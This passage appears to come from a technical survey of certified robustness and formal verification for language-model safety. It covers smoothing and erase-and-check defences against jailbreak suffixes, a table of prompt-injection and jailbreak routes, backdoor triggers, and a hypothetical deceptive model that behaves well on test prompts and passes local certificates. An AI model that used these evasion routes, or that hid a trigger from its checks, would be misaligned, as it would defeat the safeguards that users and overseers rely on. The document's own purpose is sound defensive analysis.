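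A certificate for one token would still hold despite such differences if its margin were wide enough. A certificate for a long answer is more fragile, because a single near-tie between tokens can change the rest of the answer. Batching can also change the calculation itself. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks, and *DiFR* (2025) points out that the choice can depend on the other requests in the batch. A proof about how such a model processes a prompt alone may therefore not hold when the server batches that prompt with others.

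Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 of He's answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a larger slowdown on a shared server, where a single request that needed determinism forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) instead keeps most of the standard kernels and holds the batch's shape constant through padding and scheduling. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) accepts kernels written by language models only if they are batch-invariant.

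Besides batch size, outputs can vary when a server splits a long prompt into chunks or reuses stored results from an earlier request. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of two widely used inference engines, vLLM and SGLang. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode gave bitwise identical logits in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, the same mode with one of its two attention kernels gave identical logits in 193 of 296 comparisons that varied the batch and in none of the 90 that varied the chunks.

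Qin and colleagues' own engine, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models with up to 31 billion parameters. They also proved that Vosti's logits depend only on the model, its configuration and the text so far. The proof took about 65,000 lines for 14,000 lines of engine code, and it assumes that the compiler and hardware work correctly. Vosti generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode, but more slowly than either engine's default mode.

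Determinism makes the deployed model a single function, which a practically sound verifier needs, but that function can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues note that an engine that always returned zeros would also be deterministic. Their guarantee no longer holds if the number format, compiler or hardware changes. To use the guarantee, a verifier would have to track the order of addition inside every kernel. Even the largest network in the benchmark from *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* is more than 10,000 times smaller than the smallest model in the Vosti tests.

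### Which weights the server is running

A certificate applies to one set of weights. If the developer fine-tunes the model, or switches to a quantised copy at busy times, the certificate no longer covers the model users get. The developer can record a cryptographic hash of the certified weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight does, and have the server recompute it when it loads the model. A matching hash shows that the server loaded the certified file, but the software could still quantise the weights afterwards.

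An outside assessor can instead rerun some requests on a trusted copy and compare the results. *DiFR* notes that with a deterministic engine and the same hardware, one rerun is enough and the logits must match exactly. Companies often use several types of processor and their own kernels, in which case the comparison has to allow for rounding differences. *TAO* (2025) sets a tolerance for each operation and traces any dispute to a single operation, so the server can keep its fast kernels.

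If the comparison allows each logit to differ by up to $\tau$, the margin between two logits may shrink by up to $2\tau$, so the assessor needs a proved margin larger than $2\tau$. The comparison covers only the requests that the assessor reran. A company could use the certified weights for those requests and different weights for the rest, so the assessor should choose which requests to rerun at random and without warning.

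## Which inputs a certificate covers and which prompts cause harm

Even a correct proof that holds for the deployed network covers only the inputs in its perturbation set, whereas a user can type anything. For text, researchers have mainly used three kinds of set: small balls around embeddings, lists of permitted word substitutions, and insertions of limited length. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) lists 16 earlier methods for certifying text classifiers. Four use balls around embeddings, twelve use changes to single characters or words, and none covers the free rewording of a whole sentence.

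### Most points in an embedding ball are not text

A ball in embedding space contains infinitely many vectors, but a vocabulary has finitely many tokens, so almost none of those vectors is the embedding of a word, as La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) point out in *The King is Naked*. A proof for the ball is still valid for any real words inside it, but the other vectors can block a proof that would succeed for the words alone. If the model gives a wrong answer at one vector that no user can type, the verifier has to shrink the ball to exclude it, which may also exclude real synonyms further from the center.

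Distance between embeddings is a poor measure of meaning. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, so "good" and "bad" can be close together. If a ball around "good" contains "bad", the specification requires a sentiment classifier to give the same label to a favourable review and a hostile one, and a correct classifier fails it.

Conversely, a ball of any radius can exclude a paraphrase. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska compare "the movie was good" with "an enjoyable thriller". A ball around the first contains only sequences of four vectors, one per word, so it cannot include the second, which has three words. Researchers still use balls. In 2026, Liu and colleagues certified balls around chosen words, and they suggest that this can ease concern about synonym attacks within the radius. The certificates do not cover synonyms that lie farther away.

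### Boxes around whole sentences

Casadio and colleagues measured how far sets of vectors and sets of sentences differ. They used a language model to represent each sentence as a single vector and trained classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters, the same size as the sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition. One classifier recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other medical questions.

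They then put a cube around each relevant sentence, allowing every number to change by up to $\epsilon$, and used a verifier to try to prove that the classifier's answer stays the same throughout the cube. They also generated altered sentences with typing errors, missing words or a different word order, and some machine-written rephrasings of the medical questions. The third kind of set is the smallest box that contains a sentence and a few of its altered versions. The last column of the table gives the share of altered sentences that fall inside at least one set.

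| Questions | Set around each sentence | Sets proved | Altered sentences inside a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | cube, $\epsilon=0.005$ | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Robot | cube, $\epsilon=0.05$ | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| Robot | box around altered versions | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Medical | cube, $\epsilon=0.005$ | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical | cube, $\epsilon=0.05$ | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Medical | box around altered versions | 50.09% | 28.74% |

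A developer who reported only the proof rate would choose the smallest cubes. For the medical questions, those cubes contain 10 of the 11,209 altered sentences.

The boxes do better, and the stronger, complete verifier Marabou raised the share of boxes proved to 11.69% for the robot questions and 61.57% for the medical ones. Training the classifiers on attacks inside the boxes raised it further, to 45.12% and 82.24%. However, the last column of the table counts sentences in any box, including boxes that no verifier has proved. The robot test sentences also contain only typing errors and small changes to words, so 47.67% is not an estimate of how many free rewordings would fall inside a box.

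A box can also contain a sentence with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a message asking whether the chatbot is human, and one version was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks that. If this sentence's vector lies in the box, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it.

### Word lists and insertions

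Lists of permitted substitutions avoid this reliance on vectors, because every member of the set is a text. In the earlier example of Ataei's exact method for a single attention head, 10 options for each of 20 words gave $10^{20}$ sentences. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3,000 years, so a verifier has to cover them all at once. Several of the methods Casadio and colleagues list do this with interval bounds on the whole network.

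A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ texts of 20 tokens, so a set of $10^{20}$ covers about one in $10^{80}$ of them. Most of the rest are gibberish, but they include every sensible reordering of the same request, and the set also leaves out any version with an extra word. Someone also has to draw up the list of allowed substitutions correctly, because even replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another.

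For bounded insertions, the set contains every text that keeps the original request word for word and adds at most a fixed number of tokens. If the attacker adds exactly 20 tokens at the end, there are $10^{100}$ possible suffixes. This set matches a real attack published by Zou and colleagues in 2023, in which an algorithm searches for a string of seemingly random tokens to append to a harmful request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports that suffixes of only 20 tokens succeeded up to 84% of the time, even on models whose weights the attacker could not see.

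### How harmful requests arrive

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) describes other attacks, such as requests hidden in metaphor or rare dialect, requests set inside fiction or a professional role, conversations that escalate step by step, and misleading text in documents that the system retrieves. The table compares these attacks with the three kinds of set.

| How the request arrives | Embedding ball | Word list | Bounded insertion |
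|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless string at the end | no | no | yes, up to the limit |
| Swapped synonyms | only close ones | yes, if listed | no |
| Free rewording | no | rarely | no |
| Role-play around the request | no | no | only if short, with the request intact |
| Gradual escalation over a conversation | no | no | no |
| Instructions in a document that an agent reads | no | no | only if the document is short |

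Gradual escalation is especially hard to cover, because each message may be harmless by itself and there may be no single harmful request to build a set around. When a harmful instruction is inside a document, the instruction may be 20 tokens long and the harmless text around it 10,000, so a set built around the instruction would have to allow an insertion of 10,000 tokens.

Existing certificates cover attacks that a program generates by small edits much better than attacks that a person writes. Blocking the program-generated attacks is still useful because they are easy to produce in bulk, but an attacker who meets a certified defence can switch to writing prompts by hand.

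### Randomised smoothing

Two certified defences do not use bound propagation. Each runs a model on many altered copies of the input and combines the answers, so neither requires analysing the model's weights, and model size affects only the compute needed for each run.

The first is randomised smoothing. The defender adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the input, runs the classifier, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer under this noise and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer stays the same for every input within a straight-line distance of

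$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It turns 0.9 into 1.28, 0.5 into 0 and 0.1 into −1.28. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is $0.25\times 2.56=0.64$.

The formula holds because moving the input by a distance $r$ shifts the centre of the noise by $r/\sigma$ standard deviations and leaves the noise otherwise unchanged. For any classifier, this shift can lower the converted probability of the top answer by at most $r/\sigma$ and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount. In the example, the two values start at 1.28 and −1.28, so they cannot meet until $r/\sigma$ reaches 1.28, at $r=0.64$.

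Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it from samples. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) reports that Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if the network gives the same answer for all 100,000 copies, the defender can conclude only that $p_A$ is above about 0.99993 at this confidence level, which caps the radius at 1.9 for $\sigma=0.5$. With only 100 copies, the cap falls to 0.75.

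On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues built a smoothed classifier that was correct and certified on 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. At the time, no other certified defence worked on images that large. But the radius is small. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a typical ImageNet picture, would alter each number by about a third of one brightness step.

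Gaussian noise makes no sense for tokens, because there is nothing between one token and the next. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) therefore removes tokens at random instead. The basic argument for random removal is a matter of counting. Suppose a filter reads 10 tokens chosen at random from a 50-token prompt, and an attacker has changed two of the 50. A random choice misses both with probability

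$$\frac{40}{50}\times\frac{39}{49}\approx 0.637$$

The attack can therefore affect the filter's verdict on at most 36.3% of the choices. If the filter labelled more than 86.3% of them harmful before the attack, it will still label a majority harmful afterwards. With three changed tokens, the initial share would have to be more than 99.6%, and with four, even 100% would not guarantee a majority. Keeping fewer tokens would allow for more changes, but a filter that sees only a few words of a prompt will often miss what the user is requesting.

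SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives its guarantee as a formula. If each of $N$ copies has an independent chance $\alpha$ of defeating the attack, the defence succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

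For 10 copies and $\alpha=0.8$, this is 99.4%. The weak point is the value of $\alpha$, which is calculated on the assumption that an attack always fails once at least $k$ characters of its suffix have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds in practice, because the success rate of real attacks falls gradually as more characters change. It substitutes the weaker assumption that the attack still works with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

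That is more realistic, but $\varepsilon$ comes from experiments with known attacks. An attacker who writes a request that survives spelling mistakes, as most ordinary sentences do, might lower $\alpha$ to 0.4, for which the formula gives 37%. SmoothLLM's guarantee therefore covers attacks that are fragile in the assumed way, whereas a robustness certificate covers a specified set of inputs. An assessor would need separate evidence that future attacks will be fragile in this way.

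*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) develops a general theory of smoothing defences, and a defence that only needs to query the model and so also works for closed models. The good results it reports against attacks adapted to the defence are ordinary test evidence.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues designed the second defence, erase-and-check, specifically for harmful prompts. It needs a filter that labels a text harmful or harmless. To guard against suffixes of up to $d$ tokens, it runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, and so on until it has erased $d$ tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

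The proof is that if an attacker adds at most $d$ tokens to the end of a request, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. If the filter flags the original, the program blocks the attack, whatever the added tokens are.

The certified rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests. Llama 2, a general language model instructed to act as a filter, recognised 92%. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, recognised all 120 requests in its test set. Both rates are ordinary test results and may be lower for other requests, but the proof extends them to every suffix within the limit. With $d=20$, 21 runs of the filter cover all $10^{100}$ suffixes.

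This approach also avoids much of the rounding problem, because the proof relies on the filter's actual outputs rather than a mathematical model of it. The filter must always give the same answer to the same text. If its answers vary at random, as Llama 2's did, the guarantee becomes probabilistic. The guarantee also has a small gap when an attacker adds letters directly after the last word. The tokeniser can merge them with that word into a new token, and erasing whole tokens may then never restore the original request. Erasing single characters would fix this but would require checking more versions of the prompt.

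A filter that labels everything harmful would have a certified rate of 100%, so the rate means little without the share of harmless prompts that get through. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, that share was 97% with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Each extra version of a prompt that the program checks adds another chance of a false alarm. If each version had an independent 0.1% chance, a program that checked 1,000 versions would block 63% of harmless prompts. Some false alarms can occur without a mistake by the filter, because erasing the last word of "How do I build a bomb shelter" leaves a request that a good filter should block.

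The method takes much more computation against stronger attackers. If up to $d$ added tokens form one block anywhere in a prompt of $n$ tokens, there are roughly $nd$ versions to check. If the attacker can scatter them, the program has to try every way of erasing up to $d$ tokens. On harmless prompts averaging about 14 tokens, checking with DistilBERT took 0.30 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds for six scattered tokens. A 100-token prompt with up to 20 scattered tokens has more than $5\times10^{20}$ versions. Even the single-block method would need about 200,000 runs for a 10,000-token document with a limit of 20 added tokens.

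One of the shortcuts Kumar and colleagues also tested was to check only a random 30% of the shortened versions. This caught more than 90% of the suffix attacks they generated and took under 0.03 seconds per prompt, but it provides no certificate.

Erase-and-check certifies longer suffixes than smoothing does because it blocks a prompt if even one version is harmful. Kumar and colleagues show that with a majority vote, it could certify suffixes of at most half the erasing limit, or 10 tokens when $d=20$. Blocking on a single harmful version is reasonable because attackers want harmful prompts to look harmless and have little reason to make harmless prompts look harmful.

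The method does not help against rewording, because erasing parts of a paraphrase cannot restore the original. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself for future work. The certificate also covers only the filter's label, so its value depends on how well that label matches the harm and how the developer uses the filter in a wider argument.

### What the NIST proof rules out

A proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, the US standards institute, seems to threaten all such guarantees. According to Vassilev, no finite set of guardrails can be "universally robust against adversarial prompts". The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no fixed set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics. It appeared in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, and NIST announced it on 9 June.

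The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". Vassilev shows that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, and only finitely many programs have up to $n$ bits, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts. If a checker could verify a proof of one such statement, a program could go through all prompts and proofs in order, stop at the first proof that the checker accepts, and output the prompt it concerns.

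This search program consists of a fixed part plus the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down. If $n$ is one million, it takes about 20 bits, so the whole program could easily be shorter than a million bits. But the program outputs a prompt that supposedly no program that short can output, which is a contradiction. So for large $n$ the checker can't verify any of these statements, although infinitely many are true.

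Vassilev's proof does not establish its conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of programs that output a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without knowing that length. Vassilev even takes $x$ from the set of prompts that the policy blocks. A filter that blocks everything is a counterexample to the conclusion, because it is a finite guardrail to which the theorem applies, and no harmful prompt gets past it. Such a filter is useless, but a valid proof that every useful guardrail fails would have to use the fact that useful filters let harmless prompts through, and Vassilev's proof does not use it.

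A second theorem extends the result to models with a finite context window, which can receive only finitely many prompts. The unprovable statements are again about program length. Vassilev adds that these windows allow far too many prompts for anyone to test them all. That is a good reason not to rely on testing alone, but a proof can cover a set too large to test, as erase-and-check does for suffixes. The NIST result therefore does not rule out guarantees over bounded sets of inputs, or even over all prompts that fit in the window.

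NIST recommends that developers search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible even without the theorem, because experience supports it. Vassilev cites a large public competition in 2025 in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

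## Which alignment-relevant properties can be written as specifications

A specification consists of a set of inputs and a condition on the output. For many safety properties, the condition is harder to write down than the set of inputs.

Engineers can write both halves of a specification, the set of inputs and the condition on the outputs, when the numbers have a physical meaning. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) gives the example of ACAS Xu, the oldest verification benchmark. This aircraft controller takes five measurements, such as the distance and relative speed of another aircraft, and recommends one of five actions. The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote nine properties for it. One is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.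 To state this formally, they only had to give an interval for each measurement and rule out one output.

A language model has no input that measures danger and no output that measures honesty. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls finding the right properties one of the hardest problems in the field and the one researchers discuss least. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) observes that research has concentrated on local robustness, which is well defined even when nobody can fully describe correct behaviour.

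The table lists seven properties that a safety case might need, roughly from the easiest to write down to the hardest.

| Property | Inputs it must cover | Can the output condition be written down? | What a proof would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged label | a set around one example | yes | nearby inputs get the same label, right or wrong |
| Refusal with a margin | a set around one request | yes, for the opening token | the answer opens with a refusal |
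| A forbidden string never appears | all prompts | yes | that exact string never appears |
| A probe's reading stays within limits | a set around one prompt | yes, once the probe exists | the reading stays in range, whatever it measures |
| No hidden trigger | all prompts, with and without a trigger | only in part | no trigger of a stated kind changes the behaviour |
| No help with a weapon | all conversations | only through a harm oracle | the oracle labels every answer harmless |
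| Honesty | all conversations | only in narrow domains | answers agree with a formal record or with a probe |

### Stable but wrong labels

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines local robustness as giving the same label to an image and to slightly altered versions of it. The definition does not require the label to be correct, so a network can be robust and wrong. A filter that labels every text harmless would meet it at any radius. Suppose another filter labels 90 of 100 harmful requests harmful and the other 10 harmless, and a verifier proves that no alteration in the perturbation set changes any of the 100 labels. The certified rate for an unchanged label is 100%, but the filter lets ten harmful requests through, and the proofs guarantee that it also lets through every variant of them in the perturbation set.

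Naming the required label in the specification fixes this. The filter's certified rate then falls to 90%, because the robustly wrong cases count as failures.

Someone has to supply the correct labels, so certificates exist only around labelled examples. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls this practice "data as specification" and shows how little it can cover. A test image can be much further from the nearest training image than an adversarial example is. Any ball around the training image that is large enough to include the test image would then also include the adversarial example, which would make the specification false.

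### Refusals and forbidden strings

For a refusal, the developer can list the tokens that may open one, such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". If $R$ is this list, the condition is that the best token in $R$ beats every other token by at least a margin $m$:

$$\max_{r\in R} f_r(x')-\max_{i\notin R} f_i(x')\;\ge\; m$$

Verifiers can rewrite each maximum with ReLUs, as BuFFeT does for its planes, and a positive $m$ leaves room for rounding errors.

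This specification would probably be false for many requests if it covered ordinary rewording. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports more than 3,200 runs in which researchers slightly reworded prompts that two GPT-4-series models had refused. Both models still refused more than 94% of the time, but for about a third of the original prompts at least one rewording got through, so no verifier can prove that the model refuses every rewording of those prompts. Requests for texts such as ransomware notes got through far more often than requests for executable malware, which never did.

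Many of these failures were partial compliance, where the model gives some of what the user wants. Such an answer can still satisfy a condition on the first token. The formula above also covers only whether the model refused, and a refusal may be a mistake. *RISA* (2026), a system for correcting wrong refusals, records whether the model refused and separately estimates whether it should have.

A ban on a particular string is easier to specify in one respect, because the condition can be stated exactly for whole answers and every prompt. Suppose a company wants its chatbot never to reveal an eight-digit access code. The model alone can't guarantee this if the software samples tokens at random, because any string has some chance of appearing. But a short program can check each answer before the user sees it and withhold any that contains the code. A proof that this program works covers every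 prompt and doesn't require bounds on anything inside the network.

The proof would still cover only the exact string, so the model could reveal the code by writing it backwards, spelling it out in words or giving one digit per message. A filter that lets text through as the model writes it and blocks only the eighth digit also meets the specification, but it leaves the attacker with ten codes to try.

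### Readings from inside the model

A probe is a small classifier that takes one of the model's internal vectors as input and estimates a property such as whether the prompt is dangerous. *RISA* trains its probe on the final-layer vectors of example prompts. It converts the probe's output into a score between 0 and 1, and gives no score when a vector is too different from those of the examples.

The simplest probes give a reading of $w\cdot h+b$, where $h$ is the internal vector, so "the reading stays below a limit" is as easy to write as a condition on logits. But Cordeiro and colleagues point out that VNN-LIB, the standard format for specifications, had no way to refer to hidden neurons. A developer can get around this by cutting the network off at the relevant layer and attaching the probe as its output, though the verifier still has to bound all the layers before the probe.

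*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) avoids that work by verifying only the last step of a guardrail classifier, a model that labels prompts harmful or harmless. This step turns the last hidden vector into a score, just as a probe does. The paper collects the vectors of 10,000 toxic texts, draws a box around them, and checks whether every point in the box scores above the threshold. The score rises with $w\cdot x+b$, so the check only needs the lowest value of that expression in the box, which takes the same calculation as the last step of CROWN. For example, if $w=(2,-1)$, $b=0$, and the box ranges from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 4 in the second, the lowest value is $2-4=-2$, at $(1,4)$. This box fails the check if the classifier labels a text harmful only when the value is above zero.

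Kezins and colleagues built three classifiers from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and every box failed for all three. They describe the failures as safety holes, which is too strong for some of them. As with embedding balls, some points in a box may be vectors that no text produces, and the researchers could not turn the failing vectors back into prompts.

The boxes were also poor definitions of harm. In a test on 100 harmful and 100 harmless held-out texts, a single box for GPT-2 contained 83% of the harmful ones, but only 56% of the texts inside it were harmful, so it must also have contained about 65 harmless ones. A perfect classifier would label those harmless and fail the specification. For Llama, a single box contained only 23% of the harmful texts, so even a successful proof would not have covered most of them. BERT's failures are harder to dismiss, because its smaller boxes contained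 almost no harmless texts.

Even a proof about a probe would not establish that the probe measures what its designers intended. The evidence that it does comes from labelled examples, so it is ordinary test evidence and may not hold for unfamiliar prompts.

### Hidden triggers and deceptive models

A model with a hidden trigger, or backdoor, behaves normally until its input contains a particular signal. If the signal is a string of up to 20 tokens, one could try to rule out the backdoor with a specification requiring that, for every prompt $x$ and every such string $t$, the model responds to $x$ followed by $t$ as it responds to $x$ alone.

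Some properties can only be checked by comparing two or more runs of the model, because no single answer need look wrong by itself. These are called hyperproperties. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) shows how to express them for existing verifiers by adding small auxiliary networks that generate the related inputs and define which outputs are acceptable. The combined network contains the original model at least twice, and the input set is every possible prompt instead of a small neighbourhood. Verifying such a specification for a frontier model is far beyond what verifiers can do.

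Any useful model would also violate the requirement, since adding "Answer in French" to a prompt should change the answer. The developer would have to restrict the requirement to harmful changes, which would mean defining harm.

Here, a deceptive model is one that behaves well when it recognises a test and pursues other aims when it does not. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues cited this possibility as one reason testing is not enough. Local certificates have much the same weakness. A model might compute a number $g$ from the prompt, behave well when $g$ is negative and help attackers when $g$ is positive. If no change to a prompt within $\epsilon$ moves $g$ by more than 0.1, and $g$ is about −1 on every test prompt, a perfect verifier would prove good behaviour around all of them. In real use $g$ might be about 1, and the model would misbehave just as stably. It could also be certified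 to keep its answer unchanged there, because such a certificate shows only that the model treats nearby inputs alike.

Some local certificates could expose a deceptive model. If the trigger is a string of up to 20 tokens, a proof of good behaviour over all insertions of up to that length into a test prompt would rule out the trigger for that prompt. A certificate that specifies the required behaviour would also fail if an assessor centred it on a prompt that sets off the trigger. The argument that a deceptive model can pass local certificates is therefore sound for small balls around test prompts, which are what verifiers can handle, and weaker for larger sets.

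Some triggers would fall outside even the larger sets. For example, a model might infer from thousands of lines of code that it is working inside a real company, and inserting 20 tokens into a test prompt would not recreate that evidence.

### Weapons, honesty and harm oracles

The property "the model never helps anyone build a weapon" is hard to write as a specification because it covers all conversations and nobody has formally defined "help". Kezins and colleagues say that harmful behaviour in general has no natural specification, and in their experiment they used a set of 10,000 toxic texts to define it.

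The usual workaround is a harm oracle, which is a classifier, rule or person that labels outputs harmful or harmless. The specification becomes "the oracle labels every answer harmless". A verifier can at least process this specification if the oracle is a neural network, but the value of the proof then depends on the oracle's accuracy. If the oracle wrongly flags even one harmless answer that the model can give, the specification is false and cannot be proved. If the oracle misses dangerous instructions written as verse, a model that gives such instructions in verse can still satisfy the specification.

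A low average error rate does not help much, because an oracle that misses one harmful answer in 1,000 on a test sample may miss every harmful answer that a model gives under a particular attack. Training the model to satisfy the oracle can make this worse, since a harmful answer that the oracle misses earns the same reward as a safe one. Bounds on the probability of a harmful answer depend on the oracle in the same way.

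A developer can design the oracle so that it errs mostly by rejecting harmless replies. If a bank's chatbot may only send replies from a list of 200 that its staff have approved, the oracle is a lookup, and a harmful reply passes only if the staff missed the harm. This gives a guarantee but removes nearly everything that makes a frontier model useful. The objection still applies to open-ended answers. An oracle for weapons help would also have to assess whole conversations, and perhaps several accounts together, to catch a user who collects the help in pieces.

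Honesty can mean that the model's statements match the facts or that they match what it believes. Formal descriptions of the facts exist in a few domains, such as arithmetic. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes extracting the method a network had learned for adding numbers, rewriting it as Python code, and proving with Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. Most of what people ask a chatbot has no comparable formal description. True statements can also mislead, just as a genuine photograph can when presented out of context.

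Comparing a model's statements with its beliefs would again require a probe, this time to find the beliefs among the model's internal vectors. A proof would show only that the answers agree with the probe's output. If the probe had detected what the user wants to hear instead of what the model believes, a flattering model would still satisfy the specification.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that such limits are fundamental and not just practical. Part of the argument is a proof that checking the meaning of a system's output from within the system is NP-complete, even in simplified forms. This result alone does not establish a fundamental limit, because verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, and verifiers still prove thousands of specifications about them. Nobody has written a specification for honesty or for not helping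 with weapons, and that obstacle comes before computational difficulty.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of proofs in 2024, under the name Guaranteed Safe AI. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) summarises its three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs would affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether an output meets the specification according to the world model. The AI system cannot act directly, and a "gatekeeper" lets through only outputs that pass.

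This design avoids most of the scaling problems of robustness certificates because the verifier checks a proposed action instead of the network that produced it. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, agrees that bounding the behaviour of transformers is unlikely to be practical and gives this as the reason for using gatekeepers.

The world model can be approximate. If an AI system proposes new settings for a heating plant with a safe limit of 60 degrees, it is enough to show with the model that the temperature will stay below 50. Ammann calls this a sound over-approximation, and it is the same idea as a relaxation in bound propagation, applied to the plant instead of a ReLU. The guarantee can also be probabilistic, such as at most a 1% chance that some part overheats. If long-range predictions are too hard, the verifier can instead prove that for the next two steps the plant will stay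 in a state from which a simpler backup controller could make it safe.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain internal faults, but they did not prove that the rover would land. One analysis Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. He also objects that the most serious threats are too complex to model, that nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough, that AI will not help with modelling until it is too late, and that users cannot tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them.

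In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time analysing the threats directly.

The sharpest dispute is over Tegmark and Omohundro's suggestion that machines that make DNA should come with safety proofs. Dickson replies that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body, with some 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

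Omohundro answers that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. He says he and Tegmark never proposed to compute which sequences are safe. Using a list answers the objection about simulation and makes the specification as easy to write as the one for the bank's chatbot. But the board would still have to make the hard judgement about which sequences are safe, and no proof would catch its mistakes.

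Ammann suggests a check that could cover new sequences by modelling how each protein of a virus interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This is much less work than simulating a body, though Ammann says it is too hard for current capabilities and would also reject some useful gene therapies. The check would also miss sequences that someone inserts into a cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which Dickson mentions, because these need no viral protein to get in.

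Dickson expected AI to improve at proving but saw little evidence that it would help with models and specifications. Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that AI has since made formal verification mainstream, with Claude writing a billion lines of proof code for a single project. According to Keles, humans no longer need to review the proofs, but they still need to review the definitions and models behind them, and a mistake in any of these can invalidate the result. Definitions and models are hardest to get right for the parts of software closest to the user, where no formula defines what is correct. A chatbot's answers are an extreme case. Easier proofs therefore make Guaranteed Safe AI more practical for systems that people can already model, but help much less with other systems.

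The two sides hardly disagree about frontier models in open conversation. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for making chatbots safe, because natural language is so open that formally specifying safety "seems intractable". He recommends it instead for systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology, or specify that an AI system will not exploit it. The gatekeeper is meant to keep the AI system from dealing with people directly, so it gives no assurance about a product built to talk to them.

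### ARIA's change of direction

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. In its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

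The first change came in November 2025, when ARIA stopped a funding call for teams that would have trained specialised AI systems for this work. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this area to the programme's software tools for modelling and proof.

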